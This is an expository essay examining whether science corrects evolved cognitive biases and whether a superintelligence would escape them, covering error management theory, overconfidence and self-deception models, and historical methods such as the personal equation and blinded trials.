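# Evolved Cognitive Biases: Whether Science Corrects Them and Whether a Superintelligence Would Escape Them

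## The argument from scientific progress to an unbiased superintelligence

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement or choice from a stated norm, such as logic, probability theory or accuracy. People overrate their own abilities, let irrelevant numbers sway their estimates, and answer the same question differently when the wording changes. Psychologists have studied such errors experimentally since the early 1970s, and some researchers suspect that a number of them persist because they helped our ancestors survive. Over a much longer period, scientists have found ways to notice and work around some of these errors. The philosopher David Pearce suggested that if the growth of knowledge has already weakened some evolved biases, a far more intelligent mind might be free of them altogether, including each creature's bias in favour of itself.

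In 2013 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky announced a 40,000-word paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, in *New report*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. The paper starts from the mathematician I. J. Good's conjecture that a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter version of itself, which could build a smarter one again, until the result vastly exceeded human intelligence. Yudkowsky wanted to know how much a mind gains by using its thinking to become a better thinker, and whether that process would die out or accelerate. Pearce's comment, from the forum's debates of that time, is instead about what such a mind would be like.

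He observed that as scientific knowledge grew, so did awareness and "partial correction" of "all sorts of cognitive biases" that had raised fitness in the ancestral environment. Extrapolating from this, he assumed that a full-spectrum superintelligence could access every possible first-person perspective, weigh them all impartially and act accordingly. He immediately added that he was making "a lot of contestable assumptions", and he warned of the perils of apophatic theology, the tradition of describing God only by what God is not. The warning applies here because "like us, but without the biases" also describes a superintelligence by what it lacks. He conceded that a greater capacity to take other perspectives might not lead to corresponding action. As an example, he noted that factory farming kept growing even as concern for animals increased, a trend in concern that Steven Pinker's *The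 Better Angels of Our Nature* chronicles.

A superintelligence, as most writers use the word, is a mind that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. Pearce's "full-spectrum" superintelligence must also understand conscious experience from the inside. *The Biointelligence Explosion* (Pearce, 2012) provisionally lists six requirements for it. One is the kind of reasoning that IQ tests measure, and others include a unified self, an ability to simulate other minds, and some measure of what matters and what is trivial. Pearce thinks faster digital computers clearly advance IQ-test reasoning but perhaps nothing else on the list, so he would not count a very capable computer program as a full-spectrum superintelligence.

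The argument also risks circularity. Pearce describes the perspective-taking of a full-spectrum superintelligence as "bias-free". If that is part of the definition, such a mind would trivially be unbiased, but it would remain an open question whether growing knowledge or intelligence would ever produce one.

### The five premises

The comment is only a few sentences long, and it runs together several claims that could be true or false independently:

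1. Some cognitive biases persist because they aided survival and reproduction in the environment where humans evolved.
2. Science has made people aware of such biases and has partly corrected them.
3. Greater knowledge or intelligence caused the correction, and more of it will carry the correction further.
4. Partiality to one's own perspective is one of these biases.
5. A mind free of this partiality would weigh all first-person perspectives impartially and act accordingly.

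Pearce presents the evolutionary origin of the biases and their partial correction as observations, but his causal claim is much stronger than anything he observed. He wrote that knowledge and correction had grown in parallel, which is a correlation, and an extrapolation from it is only as reliable as the explanation of what caused it. Individual scientists may have become less biased because they knew more, or they may have stayed about as biased as before while blind trials and hostile reviewers caught their mistakes. In the second case, a single mind could become far more intelligent and still lack whatever corrected those mistakes. "Knowledge or intelligence" also combines two different things, since a person can read everything about a bias without becoming more intelligent, and an intelligent person may never have heard of it.

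Even with the cause settled, partial correction in the past is compatible with a ceiling. Scientists may have dealt with the easy biases first.

If a bias exists because it served reproduction rather than truth, it looks like a local accident of human history, and there is no obvious reason for a differently made mind to share it. But this evolutionary premise can also be used against Pearce. A bias that was useful to a creature with little time and a small brain might be useful to any mind with limits, which would include a superintelligence.

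The argument's claim about self-partiality needs its own defence, because the historical record could be exactly as Pearce describes without showing that science corrects this bias. Scientists might correct many errors about probability, distance and memory without changing how much weight people give to their own interests. The last premise also combines two steps, weighing perspectives equally and then acting on the result, and Pearce himself doubted the second.

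### What makes an error a bias

All five premises use the word "bias", so the argument is valid only if the word means the same thing in each. In *Bias*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly (2022) defends what he calls a norm-theoretic account, on which an objectionable bias involves a systematic departure from an objective norm or standard of correctness. The word can also be used without criticism, as when *Bias* describes a coin that departs from the standard set by fair coins because it lands heads too often. A referee who favours one team, however, violates a norm of impartiality that referees ought to respect.

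Calling a judgement biased requires saying which norm it departs from. The same habit can be a fault by the norm of accuracy but not by the norm of survival, and evolutionary explanations of bias depend on that difference. Some philosophers prefer to define bias functionally, as whatever leads a mind to one definite answer when the evidence leaves several open. Bias in this neutral sense is not a defect, since a mind without it could not settle on an answer in such cases. Pearce plainly means the kind of bias that counts as a mistake.

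Bias differs from noise, ignorance and preference. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy every morning is biased, and averaging its readings will not remove the error. A scale whose readings scatter evenly around the true weight is only noisy, so the average of enough readings will be about right. Someone who has never learned how far away Saturn is will guess badly, but can correct this ignorance by looking up the answer, while a biased judge can have all the relevant facts and still err in the same direction. A preference, such as liking tea more than coffee, breaks no norm by itself.

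The distinction people most often miss is between a bias and a heuristic. A heuristic is a simple rule that saves time or effort and is right often enough to be useful. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman give the example of judging distance by eye. Nearer objects usually look sharper, so sharpness is a fair guide to distance. But people overestimate distances on hazy days, when outlines blur, and underestimate them on very clear days. The heuristic is the rule that sharper objects are nearer, and the bias is the error this rule causes in haze or very clear air. The two errors might cancel out over a year of mixed weather, but they would still be systematic, because anyone who knows the weather can predict the direction of the error.

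Tversky and Kahneman described three heuristics of this sort for judgements of probability and quantity. With representativeness, people judge how likely a thing is to belong to a category by how much it resembles that category. With availability, they estimate how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. With adjustment from an anchor, they start from a number already in view and move away from it. Tversky and Kahneman considered all three economical and usually effective, so anyone trying to remove the biases has to ask what would replace the heuristics.

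Six biases recur in the literature on this question. Each has a norm that it breaks.

| Bias | Everyday example | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | A friend jokes that a used car must be worth 90,000 dollars, and the buyer's own estimate creeps up. | An irrelevant number should leave an estimate where it was. |
| Framing effect | A shopper buys mince with the label "80% lean" and passes over the same mince with the label "20% fat". | The same option deserves the same choice under either description. |
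| Loss aversion | A man with healthy savings refuses a coin toss that would win him 30 dollars or cost him 20. | A small bet matters only through its effect on total wealth. |
| Overconfidence | A builder is "90 per cent sure" of every finishing date and meets about half of them. | Confidence should match how often one turns out to be right. |
| Myside bias | A voter picks apart a poll that is bad for her party and accepts an equally shaky one that is good for it. | Evidence on both sides deserves the same scrutiny. |
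| Egocentric bias | Two flatmates each believe that they do 70 per cent of the washing-up. | Beliefs should fit the facts, and the shares cannot exceed 100 per cent. |

### Two gambles with the same payoffs

The man who refuses the coin toss is a debatable case. Perhaps he simply hates losing, and then his refusal looks more like a taste than an error. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky published a pair of questions that gets round this difficulty, and Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, restate it. In one question a person has just received 1,000 dollars on top of whatever they own, and must choose between:

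- A: an even chance of winning a further 1,000 dollars or nothing
- B: a further 500 dollars for certain

Most people chose B. In the other question the gift is 2,000 dollars, and the choice is between:

- C: an even chance of losing 1,000 dollars or nothing
- D: a loss of 500 dollars for certain

Here most people chose C. But the two questions offer the same choice once the gifts are included. Options A and C each leave a person either 2,000 or 1,000 dollars richer than at the start, with equal chances, while B and D each leave them exactly 1,500 dollars richer. The majority still switched from the safe option to the risky one.

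Economists state the broken norm with expected utility theory, which tells a chooser to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Let W be a person's wealth before the gift and u(x) the value to them of having x dollars in all. Then

A and C are both worth ½·u(W + 2,000) + ½·u(W + 1,000),

B and D are both worth u(W + 1,500).

The function u can have any shape, but anyone who ranks B above A must also rank D above C. A cautious person may choose B and D, and a gambler may choose A and C. Neither is making a mistake, because these choices reflect their preferences. Choosing B and then C is inconsistent, whatever the person's attitude to risk. Removing the bias would leave both people's appetite for risk unchanged, but they would apply it consistently.

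Bini and colleagues write as if the same participants answered both questions, but Kahneman and Tversky put each question to a separate group, so the experiment did not show that any individual gave contradictory answers. However, if the two groups were alike, at least some people would have given the majority answer to both questions, because two majorities of the same population must overlap.

People err by ignoring the gift. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) illustrate this with a 20-dollar bet on a coin toss. Standard theory treats the bet as a choice between one's present wealth and an even chance of ending up 20 dollars above or below it. Hardly anyone thinks that way about small sums. People see a possible gain and a possible loss, measured from where they stand now, and they tend to be cautious about gains and willing to gamble to avoid a loss. The paired gambles do not test loss aversion,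 which is the further claim that a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size.

The same reversal occurs when the choice involves lives instead of money. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that under the safe programme "200 people will be saved", and 72 per cent chose it over a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. A second group read that 400 people would die under the safe programme, which is the same outcome, and only 22 per cent chose it.

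Bini and colleagues divide rationality into preferences, which should follow expected utility, and beliefs, which should follow Bayes' law, the rule of probability theory for revising a belief given new evidence. They tested large language models, AI systems trained first to predict text and then to answer and act. Because these models can take the same tests as people, they provide evidence on how bias relates to capability, though none of those tested was anything like a superintelligence.

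Percentages are enough to describe choices between two options. When an experiment yields scores, researchers usually report an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread within a group. They call it d, or g when they correct for small samples. Suppose that students who take a course on reasoning score half a standard deviation higher than students who do not, so that d = 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 69 per cent of those who took the course will score above the average of those who did not, though the two groups' scores will still overlap a lot.

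### Which norm does self-partiality break?

The flatmates in the table are wrong about a fact, as a month of careful counting would show. Kelly describes a similar error, in which people judge themselves more favourably than their peers, and more favourably than the evidence warrants. In both cases the standard is accuracy. Pearce's premise needs more, because egocentric bias as he uses the term includes treating one's own standpoint as more important than the facts warrant, and it is much less clear what the relevant facts would be. The supposed mistake is treating one's own view as the one that counts, rather than merely having a view from a particular place. A robot also sees the world from wherever its sensors are, and that is not a delusion.

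Pearce does think that this is a mistake, an intellectual failure to grasp something objective about other minds. Yet a thoroughly selfish person could take B and D every time, update every belief by Bayes' law, and count the dishes correctly. Such a person would violate none of the norms that psychologists use to identify the other biases. Showing that the egoist is mistaken requires a further norm, that equal interests deserve equal weight whoever has them, and Pearce has to show that a mind would come to accept it by seeing the world more accurately. He also holds that natural selection has strongly favoured the egocentric delusion for hundreds of millions of years. That might explain why it is so common, but an attitude can be common and useful without being an error.

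## How a biased judgement can aid survival

A person who hears a rustle in long grass might run from the wind, which wastes a little energy, or ignore a snake, which can be fatal. Nobody can tell the two sounds apart every time, so the most a listener can do is lean towards the less harmful mistake. The psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss based an evolutionary account of bias on this difference in harm, and in 2000 they named the account error management theory. They argued that if one error reliably harmed our ancestors more than the other, natural selection would have favoured a bias towards the less harmful error, even if that bias made people wrong more often overall.

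### The threshold for treating a sign as danger

Let p be the probability that the rustle is a snake. Suppose that a correct response costs nothing, that running from the wind costs C_false alarm, and that staying put beside a snake costs C_miss. Someone who runs pays only if there is no snake, so running costs (1 − p) × C_false alarm on average. Someone who stays pays only if there is one, so staying costs p × C_miss. Running is the cheaper policy when

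(1 − p) × C_false alarm < p × C_miss,

which rearranges to

p > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss).

If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is one half, and the best policy is to act on whichever possibility is more likely. If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 99, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 99), or 1 per cent. At exactly 1 per cent, fleeing and staying have the same expected harm, and at any higher probability of danger, fleeing is better.

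Suppose a person hears 100 rustles, each with a 2 per cent chance of being a snake. Someone who always runs will be wrong about 98 times and lose 98 units. Someone who never runs will be wrong only about two times but will lose 198 units, roughly twice as much.

The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse applied the same reasoning to the body's defences and called it the smoke detector principle, because people accept a detector that goes off at burnt toast so that it will not miss a fire. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) gives the example of a noise that might be a lion. Fleeing uses 100 calories and an attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, so it is worth fleeing whenever the chance of a lion is above 100/10,000, again 1 per cent. Nesse's formula looks different only because it counts the calories used in fleeing even when the lion is real. Failing to flee from a real lion is then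 9,900 calories worse than fleeing, and 100/(100 + 9,900) is the same 1 per cent.

Nesse's conclusion that 99 per cent of responses will be false alarms holds for noises right at the threshold, but an animal that also runs from unmistakable roars will be right more often. Even so, as he argues, cough, fever and anxiety can occur needlessly most of the time in a healthy body, which helps to explain why doctors can often suppress them safely. Suppressing them is occasionally dangerous, as when a patient develops pneumonia because drugs stopped the coughing after an operation.

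Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, ask how much evidence a creature should need before it reacts. They count a judgement as unbiased if it favours whichever explanation makes the evidence more likely. In their example there are nine sticks for every snake. If missing a snake does 50 times as much harm as jumping at a stick, the creature should jump even at a shape that is five times as typical of sticks as of snakes, although such a shape has only about a 2 per cent chance of being a snake. Where snakes are rare and nearly harmless, the opposite bias is best, and the creature should jump only when the evidence for a snake is strong.

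With this one idea Haselton and Nettle try to explain a long list of known biases. Listeners judge a sound that is growing louder to be nearer than a fading sound at the same distance, which gives them a head start if something is about to hit them. A single bout of stomach illness can put a person off a food for a very long time. Men tend to overestimate women's sexual interest, which Haselton and Buss put down to the reproductive cost of a missed opportunity, while women tend to underestimate men's willingness to commit, because desertion would have left them raising a child alone. (The benchmark in many of these studies is what the other sex reports about itself, which is not a perfect measure of the truth.)

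Optimism fits the same pattern. If a failed attempt does little harm and success brings a large benefit, overrating one's chances is better than giving up on something achievable. We would therefore expect people to be easily alarmed by outside threats but hopeful about their own efforts, like the "paranoid optimist" of the title. Drivers, for instance, think themselves less likely than average to have an accident, but lose this confidence when they imagine themselves as passengers.

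### Does caution require a false belief?

The sum above justifies an action but does not obviously justify a false belief. This is the main objection to error management theory as an account of biased thinking, and the psychologist Ryan McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett raise it in *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009). People look both ways before crossing a road even when they are almost certain that no car is coming, because they correctly believe that there might be one and looking takes almost no effort. Natural selection could have produced the same caution by giving people accurate beliefs and a rule to look when in doubt.

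McKay and Dennett add that even if a mind does produce false alarms in the form of beliefs, no single false alarm is useful. A smoke detector that caught every fire and never went off by mistake would be better than one with false alarms. The false beliefs would therefore be a tolerable by-product of a useful system. McKay and Dennett also survey candidates for false beliefs that are useful in themselves, and accept only positive illusions, such as an inflated view of one's own abilities, one's partner or one's prospects of recovery. Part of their evidence is that HIV patients with unrealistically hopeful views survived longer, but this is a correlation, and the hopeful patients may have been healthier in ways nobody measured.

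McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, turn the objection into a condition that the theory has to meet. They distinguish biased behaviour, which makes one kind of error more often than the other, from biased belief, which departs systematically from what Bayes' law would recommend on the same evidence. Unequal losses from the two errors are enough to explain biased behaviour. A creature that has accurate beliefs and takes those losses into account when deciding whether to act cannot do better by distorting its beliefs as well, and it may do worse. Suppose running needlessly brings a loss of 1 and staying near a snake brings a loss of 99. The true chance of a snake is 0.5 per cent, but a nervous walker puts it at 2 per cent. The average loss is 0.995 from running and 0.495 from staying, yet the walker runs, because he has counted the danger both in the size of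 the loss and in the inflated probability.

Distorted beliefs can still aid survival if something prevents accurate ones. For example, Bayesian reasoning might require too much brain tissue. A belief that errs in the safe direction would then be better than one that errs at random or in the dangerous direction. McKay and Efferson point out that Haselton and Nettle do not state the assumption that such an obstacle exists. Johnson and colleagues (2013) include it in a later defence of the theory, calling biases the best way to manage errors "under cognitive and evolutionary constraints". Such constraints might come from the resources that computation requires, which matter for any finite mind and bear on how far it could correct itself.

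An experiment in Zurich shows how the two explanations can differ. For *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020) recruited 670 people to guess a hidden colour. A die roll gave the colour a one-in-three chance of being red, and otherwise it was blue. Each participant received a private hint that was right 60 per cent of the time. In one version, a wrong guess left people 6 francs worse off than a right one, whatever the colour. In another, a wrong guess cost 12 francs if the colour was red.

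By Bayes' law, someone with a red hint and nothing else to go on should put the chance of red at 43 per cent. If both kinds of mistake carry the same penalty, it makes sense to guess red only when that chance is above 50 per cent, so this person should guess blue. If the penalty is 12 for missing red and 6 for wrongly guessing it, the threshold falls to 6/(6 + 12), or a third, and this person should guess red, even though their belief is unchanged and still accurate. The participants guessed red far more often when the penalty for missing it was higher, and they made more mistakes as a result, because the colour was usually blue.

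Efferson and colleagues also tried to trigger a distorted belief. Some researchers think that humans evolved to suspect hidden agents behind chance events because overlooking an enemy was so dangerous. So on some screens, they described the payoffs for red as rewards and punishments from someone ("we will punish you") instead of rises and falls in income. This wording had no detectable effect. The result does not refute the idea, since a few words on a screen are a weak substitute for a real enemy, but it shows that people can make lopsided errors for reasons unrelated to distorted belief.

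### Overconfidence in a contest

Some biases might pay because of how other people respond. The political scientists Dominic Johnson and James Fowler modelled one such case in *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (2009), which the journal *Nature* published in 2011. Two individuals want a resource worth r. If only one claims it, that one gets it for nothing. If both claim it they fight, each pays a cost c, and the stronger takes the prize. The expected payoff is therefore

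P(win) × (r − c) − P(lose) × c + P(unopposed) × r.

Neither rival can see exactly how strong the other is. In the simplest version, each is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate the other by ε. Each also has a fixed error k about its own strength, which is zero for an accurate individual and positive for an overconfident one. Every individual claims the resource if it thinks it is stronger than its rival.

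When r/c is greater than 3/2, the only stable population consists entirely of overconfident individuals, who overrate themselves by exactly ε. Between 1/3 and 3/2, a mixture of overconfident and underconfident individuals is stable, and so is an accurate population if errors about rivals are small. Below 1/3, underconfident individuals can take over the population. In Johnson and Fowler's more realistic version of the model, errors about rivals follow a bell curve. Overconfidence then evolves when r/c is above roughly 0.7, underconfidence evolves when it is below that, and accuracy is stable only at the threshold. The more uncertain people are about their rivals, the larger the bias that evolves.

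Suppose a prize is worth 10 points and fighting for it uses up 4, win or lose. Fighting an equal opponent yields an average of 1 point (half of 10, minus 4), while walking away yields nothing. Fighting is worthwhile whenever the chance of winning is above 40 per cent. But under the rule, an individual with a 45 per cent chance gives up, because that individual is probably the weaker one. A somewhat inflated self-image corrects for this. It also lets the individual win some prizes unopposed, when a stronger rival misjudges the situation and backs off.

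McKay and Dennett's objection applies here too. The false belief helps only because the rule compares strengths and ignores the stakes. An accurate individual who could weigh the possible gain against the possible loss would also fight at 45 per cent. Johnson and Fowler grant that their overconfident players act as if they had calculated the risk, and suggest that evolution may have favoured the shortcut because it was quicker or took less effort. The model therefore shows only that overconfidence can beat accuracy among creatures restricted to this rule.

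No one knows what r/c, the value of a prize relative to the cost of fighting over it, was for our ancestors. The model explains human overconfidence only if this ratio was high, because a low ratio produces underconfidence. Inferring a high ratio from the overconfidence itself would be circular.

### Believing one's own lies

The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others, which nobody does in Johnson and Fowler's model. *The Evolution and Psychology of Self-Deception*, which he published with the psychologist William von Hippel in 2011, sets out the argument in detail. People who knowingly lie may give themselves away through nervousness, the effort of hiding it, or the mental strain of keeping the truth and the story apart. A car dealer who has convinced himself that a faulty gearbox is sound shows none of these signs,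 and if the buyer later complains, he can honestly say he meant no harm.

The theory has to account for the harm self-deception can do to the deceiver. Someone who lies about where the food is and comes to believe the lie will also go hungry. McKay and Dennett raised this problem against Trivers's earlier version, along with two others: people often deceive themselves with no audience, and in 2009 there was no direct evidence that self-deceivers fool anyone. McKay and his collaborators had some preliminary evidence that they don't. They let strangers talk briefly and then play an anonymous game of trust, in which each player could double the stakes with one chosen partner. People who scored high on a self-deception questionnaire were less likely to be chosen. Lying also works without self-deception. Li, Szolnoki and colleagues (2016), in *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in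 the resource competition game*, treat bluffing and overconfidence as separate traits, and note that bluffing brings a clear though risky advantage while overconfidence can harm the person who has it.

Better evidence for Trivers came in 2019 from an experiment by Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele. After participants took a test, the experimenters told half of them that they could earn money by persuading others that they had done well. In private, this half then overrated their performance more than the rest did. The experimenters also raised some participants' confidence through partly random feedback, which made them more persuasive. This is good evidence that an opportunity to persuade can inflate private belief and that the inflated belief can help persuade others, though an effect in a modern laboratory cannot establish that natural selection produced the mechanism for this purpose.

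### Old rules in new surroundings

A rule that once worked well can also stop working because the world has changed. Evolutionary psychologists call this mismatch. People need less evidence to learn to fear snakes and spiders than to learn to fear guns, cars or electrical outlets, though these kill far more people in a modern city. Haselton and Nettle report that in experiments pairing pictures with electric shocks, people overestimate how often the shocks followed pictures of snakes and spiders, but not pictures of damaged outlets.

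Suppose that a snakebite used to do 99 times as much harm as running away needlessly, and that antivenom has reduced this to 9 times. By the threshold formula, the minimum chance of a bite that justifies running has risen from 1 per cent to 10 per cent, so anyone who still runs at 3 per cent is now overcautious. The probability of danger can change as well. *Evolutionary psychiatry* (2016) traces much needless anxiety to defences that suited a more dangerous world and are still triggered in a safer one.

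Cooperation between strangers may be another case. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two players meet only once, and each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Many people cooperate anyway. Haselton and Nettle suggest that people in small ancestral groups would meet almost every partner again, so anyone who wrongly thought they could cheat safely stood to lose a lot. They grant that there are several competing explanations.

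The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that our ancestors learned about risks by counting cases and that percentages are a recent invention, so experiments that use percentages may make people look worse at reasoning than they are. Haselton and Buss (2003), in *Biases in Social Judgment*, list this among several challenges to the view that human reasoning is deeply flawed. The others are that psychologists have sometimes judged reasoning by the wrong standard and that some biases serve a purpose.

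In 1995 Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage tested the claim by giving people problems in two versions, one with percentages and one with counts. In one problem, 1 per cent of the women in a screening programme have breast cancer, and a mammogram is positive for 80 per cent of women who have it and 9.6 per cent of those who do not. Asked for the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer, most people guess far too high. The second version gives the same facts as counts. Ten of every 1,000 women have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive, as do 95 of the 990 others. It is then easy to see that 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, or just under 8 per cent. Across fifteen such problems, people reasoned correctly 16 per cent of the time with percentages and 46 per cent with counts.

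The wording therefore accounts for a good part of the error. But more than half of the answers were still wrong, and using counts also shortens the arithmetic, so the improvement need not come from a mind adapted to counting. The error with percentages also occurs outside the laboratory, since doctors and patients see test results in that form.

### How far the evolutionary explanations can be tested

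It is easy to invent a past in which a present bias would have been useful, so an evolutionary explanation is more convincing when it predicts something nobody had looked for, such as when the bias should grow or who should lack it. Haselton and Nettle give good examples. Darkness, which once made attack more likely, strengthens stereotypes of other ethnic groups as violent but has little effect on stereotypes of them as lazy. Vampire bats, which drink only fresh blood from living animals, have little use for learned food aversions and do not form them. It is hard to see why a general flaw in reasoning would produce either pattern.

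The theory can also explain cases that seem to contradict it. People underestimate their risk of illness, although a defence that worked like a smoke detector would exaggerate it. Haselton and Nettle reply that people are really being optimistic about their own efforts to stay healthy, which the theory also predicts. They may be right, but if both worry and complacency about disease count as support for the theory, attitudes to disease are a weak test of it. Settling such questions would require knowing the relative harm each error did to our ancestors, which nobody can measure directly. *On aims and methods of psychiatry* (2014) also points out that there was no single ancestral environment, because threats and the defences against them kept changing.

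Experiments often fail to show what people believe. To reveal a false belief, an experiment has to make people do worse when they act on it. In one computer game that McKay and Efferson discuss, players predicted whether the next spot they searched would hold fruit, and they expected streaks although the sequence was as random as a coin toss. The game's designers, Andreas Wilke and Clark Barrett, suggested that this habit came from foraging, because food tends to grow in clumps. Both kinds of wrong guess carried the same penalty, so a difference in penalties could not explain the result. But every guessing strategy does equally well with a fair coin, so even a player who knew that the sequence was random lost nothing by betting on streaks.

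The threshold formula is mathematically sound, and people's responses do match it when one kind of error is more harmful than another. There is also fairly strong evidence that some fears and aversions are specialised for dangers our ancestors faced. For most of the biases in question, it remains a conjecture that natural selection built false beliefs into human judgement because they were useful. Positive illusions are the best candidate for such beliefs.

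### What knowledge should do to each kind of bias

If a bias exists because one kind of error does more harm than another, learning about the bias should change very little. A reader who understands the formula should still run from a 2 per cent chance of a snake. But a walker with better information, who can tell a viper from a branch at ten metres, will run less often without being any less safe, and Nesse makes the same point about defences in general. Evidence should also correct false beliefs that persist only because the truth is hard to find. In experiments where people press keys to try to control random events, their sense of control disappears once they get explicit feedback that the keys do nothing. A superintelligence that was unsure of something important would face the same calculation as the walker. It would be right to make many minor errors to avoid a ruinous one, though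 it could do so with accurate beliefs.

People with a bias that comes from mismatch should recognise it as a mistake once they know the present facts, but the reaction may persist. Haselton and Nettle describe people who watched an experimenter fill two bottles from the same box of sugar and still avoided the one labelled "NOT sodium cyanide". Others knew that AIDS does not spread through mere contact but were still uncomfortable at the thought of spending five minutes near someone who had it. A fear of snakes tends to return even after successful treatment. In such cases, changing the surroundings or the way a question is asked should help more than an explanation.

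A bias that serves a social strategy should be the hardest to shift with facts, because the person gains from being wrong. It should grow when there is an audience to win over, as it did in Schwardmann and van der Weele's experiment, and shrink when there is nothing to gain. Haselton and Nettle report that people stop inflating their ratings when they judge third parties instead of themselves, though error management theory predicts this too. If some of the biases Pearce had in mind are of this kind, teaching people about them would leave their cause in place, and changing what people gain from them would help more.

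## How science corrects for biased observers

Scientists have made most of their progress against bias by changing how they work rather than by trying to think without it. The English lawyer and philosopher Francis Bacon favoured this approach in his *Novum Organum* (1620). He sorted human errors into four kinds of "idol". Idols of the tribe are common to everyone, idols of the cave come from a person's temperament and education, idols of the marketplace from careless use of words, and idols of the theatre from grand philosophical systems. The evolved biases that Pearce had in mind would be idols of the tribe.

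One of Bacon's examples would now count as myside bias. Once people have adopted an opinion, he wrote, they collect whatever supports it and overlook or explain away the rest. He retold an old story in which priests showed a man their temple's pictures of sailors who had made vows to the gods and survived a shipwreck. The man asked where he could see the ones who had made their vows and drowned. *Observer bias*, part of the James Lind Library's online history of fair tests in medicine, includes the passage among its historical records.

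Bacon thought people would need more than effort to overcome such habits. He compared his method to a ruler, which lets someone with an unsteady hand draw a straight line. Later scientists developed methods to correct for several specific errors.

### Measuring an observer's error and subtracting it

In January 1796 Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal at Greenwich, dismissed his assistant David Kinnebrook for timing the passage of stars about 0.8 seconds later than Maskelyne did. Mollon and Perkins (1996) describe the method both men used in *Errors of judgement at Greenwich in 1796*. The observer counted the beats of a clock as a star drifted across five vertical wires in the telescope. He noted the star's distance from a wire at the beats just before and after it crossed, and used these distances to estimate the crossing time to a tenth of a second. The Greenwich clock was set from these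 estimates, and navigators relied on it to find their longitude. A clock error of 0.8 seconds corresponds to about 370 metres at the equator.

Maskelyne supposed that Kinnebrook had slipped into a confused method of his own. Mollon and Perkins analysed the original notebooks and found that Kinnebrook's readings were more scattered than Maskelyne's, as well as late. But Maskelyne also unconsciously favoured certain digits when he estimated tenths of a second. Kinnebrook's timing may not have been the real reason for his dismissal. Maskelyne had been urging him to marry a friend's niece, and Kinnebrook had refused less than a fortnight before the dismissal.

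The German astronomer Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel later took up the case. In an 1819 letter quoted in *Constant differences* (Hoffmann, 2007), Bessel still thought that an observer could learn to time the crossings correctly, and he had taken great trouble to train himself. He then compared his timings with his colleagues' and found that Henrik Walbeck recorded crossings 1.04 seconds later than he did, and Friedrich Argelander 1.22 seconds later. Bessel also reasoned that the difference between Kinnebrook's times and Maskelyne's had to be involuntary, because Kinnebrook must have wanted to get closer to Maskelyne's times and had failed.

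Suppose that a star crosses the wire at time t, that observer A records it with an error e_A, and that observer B records it with an error e_B. The difference between their records is

(t + e_A) − (t + e_B) = e_A − e_B.

Subtracting one observer's time from another's cancels out the true time, so the two can measure how much their errors differ without knowing when the star crossed. Astronomers came to call this correction the personal equation. Subtracting 1.04 seconds from Walbeck's times makes them agree with Bessel's, but it does not make either set of times correct. Bessel admitted that he was certainly not observing correctly, and that at least two of his three colleagues were not either.

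The correction also works only while each observer's error stays constant. In 1823 Bessel wrote to another colleague, Friedrich Struve, that the difference between the two of them was changing. For everyday work, astronomers used a simpler remedy and had one person make a whole series of observations. A constant error cancels when one observer measures the interval between two stars, just as the true time cancels when two observers are compared. Later, astronomers built recording instruments that reduced the differences between observers.

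### Hiding information

An observer's expectations cause a different sort of error, which scientists control by keeping the observer ignorant. In 1784 Louis XVI appointed a commission, whose members included Benjamin Franklin and the chemist Antoine Lavoisier, to investigate "animal magnetism", an invisible fluid with which the physician Franz Mesmer claimed to cure disease. Mesmer's patients did go into convulsions, but the commissioners suspected that imagination was responsible, so they set out to test the effects of imagination and magnetism separately. Mesmer refused to let anyone examine his methods, but his associate Charles Deslon cooperated.

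Donaldson (2014), in *The Royal Commission on Animal Magnetism*, translates Lavoisier's account of the experiments. Deslon magnetised one tree in an orchard, and the commissioners led a blindfolded boy of about twelve to several others. He reacted more strongly at each one and lost consciousness at the fourth, far from the magnetised tree. A woman had a fit when the commissioners handed her the fourth of several ordinary cups. Afterwards she drank calmly from the cup Deslon had magnetised and said it had done her good.

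The commissioners tested another woman under both conditions. At Franklin's house, she had convulsions within three minutes when she wrongly believed that someone was magnetising her. On another day, they seated her in a doorway where paper had replaced the door, and a doctor on the other side magnetised her through it for half an hour without her knowledge. According to Mesmer's theory, the fluid should have passed easily through the paper, but she chatted cheerfully throughout and said that she felt well.

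Hiding information from the patients controls only for the patients' expectations. The commissioners knew what was happening, and might have seen what they expected to see. A double-blind test also hides which treatment each patient received from whoever judges the results. Kaptchuk (2011), in *A brief history of the evolution of methods to control observer biases*, describes an early one from Milwaukee in 1879–80, in which neither the patients nor the experimenters knew who was taking a homeopathic remedy and who a sugar pill.

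Kaptchuk shows that doctors first used blind tests on mesmerists, homeopaths and sellers of metal healing rods, whose claims they already disbelieved. They began testing conventional treatments in the same way only around the end of the nineteenth century.

The best way to measure the effect of blinding is to have two people assess the same patient, only one of whom knows the treatment. Simply Psychology's *Observer Bias* summarises a 2013 review by Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues of 16 trials that did this with a total of 2,854 patients. The assessors who knew the treatment exaggerated its effect by about 68 per cent on average. If blinded assessors saw a 10-point benefit, the others would typically have seen a benefit of about 17 points.

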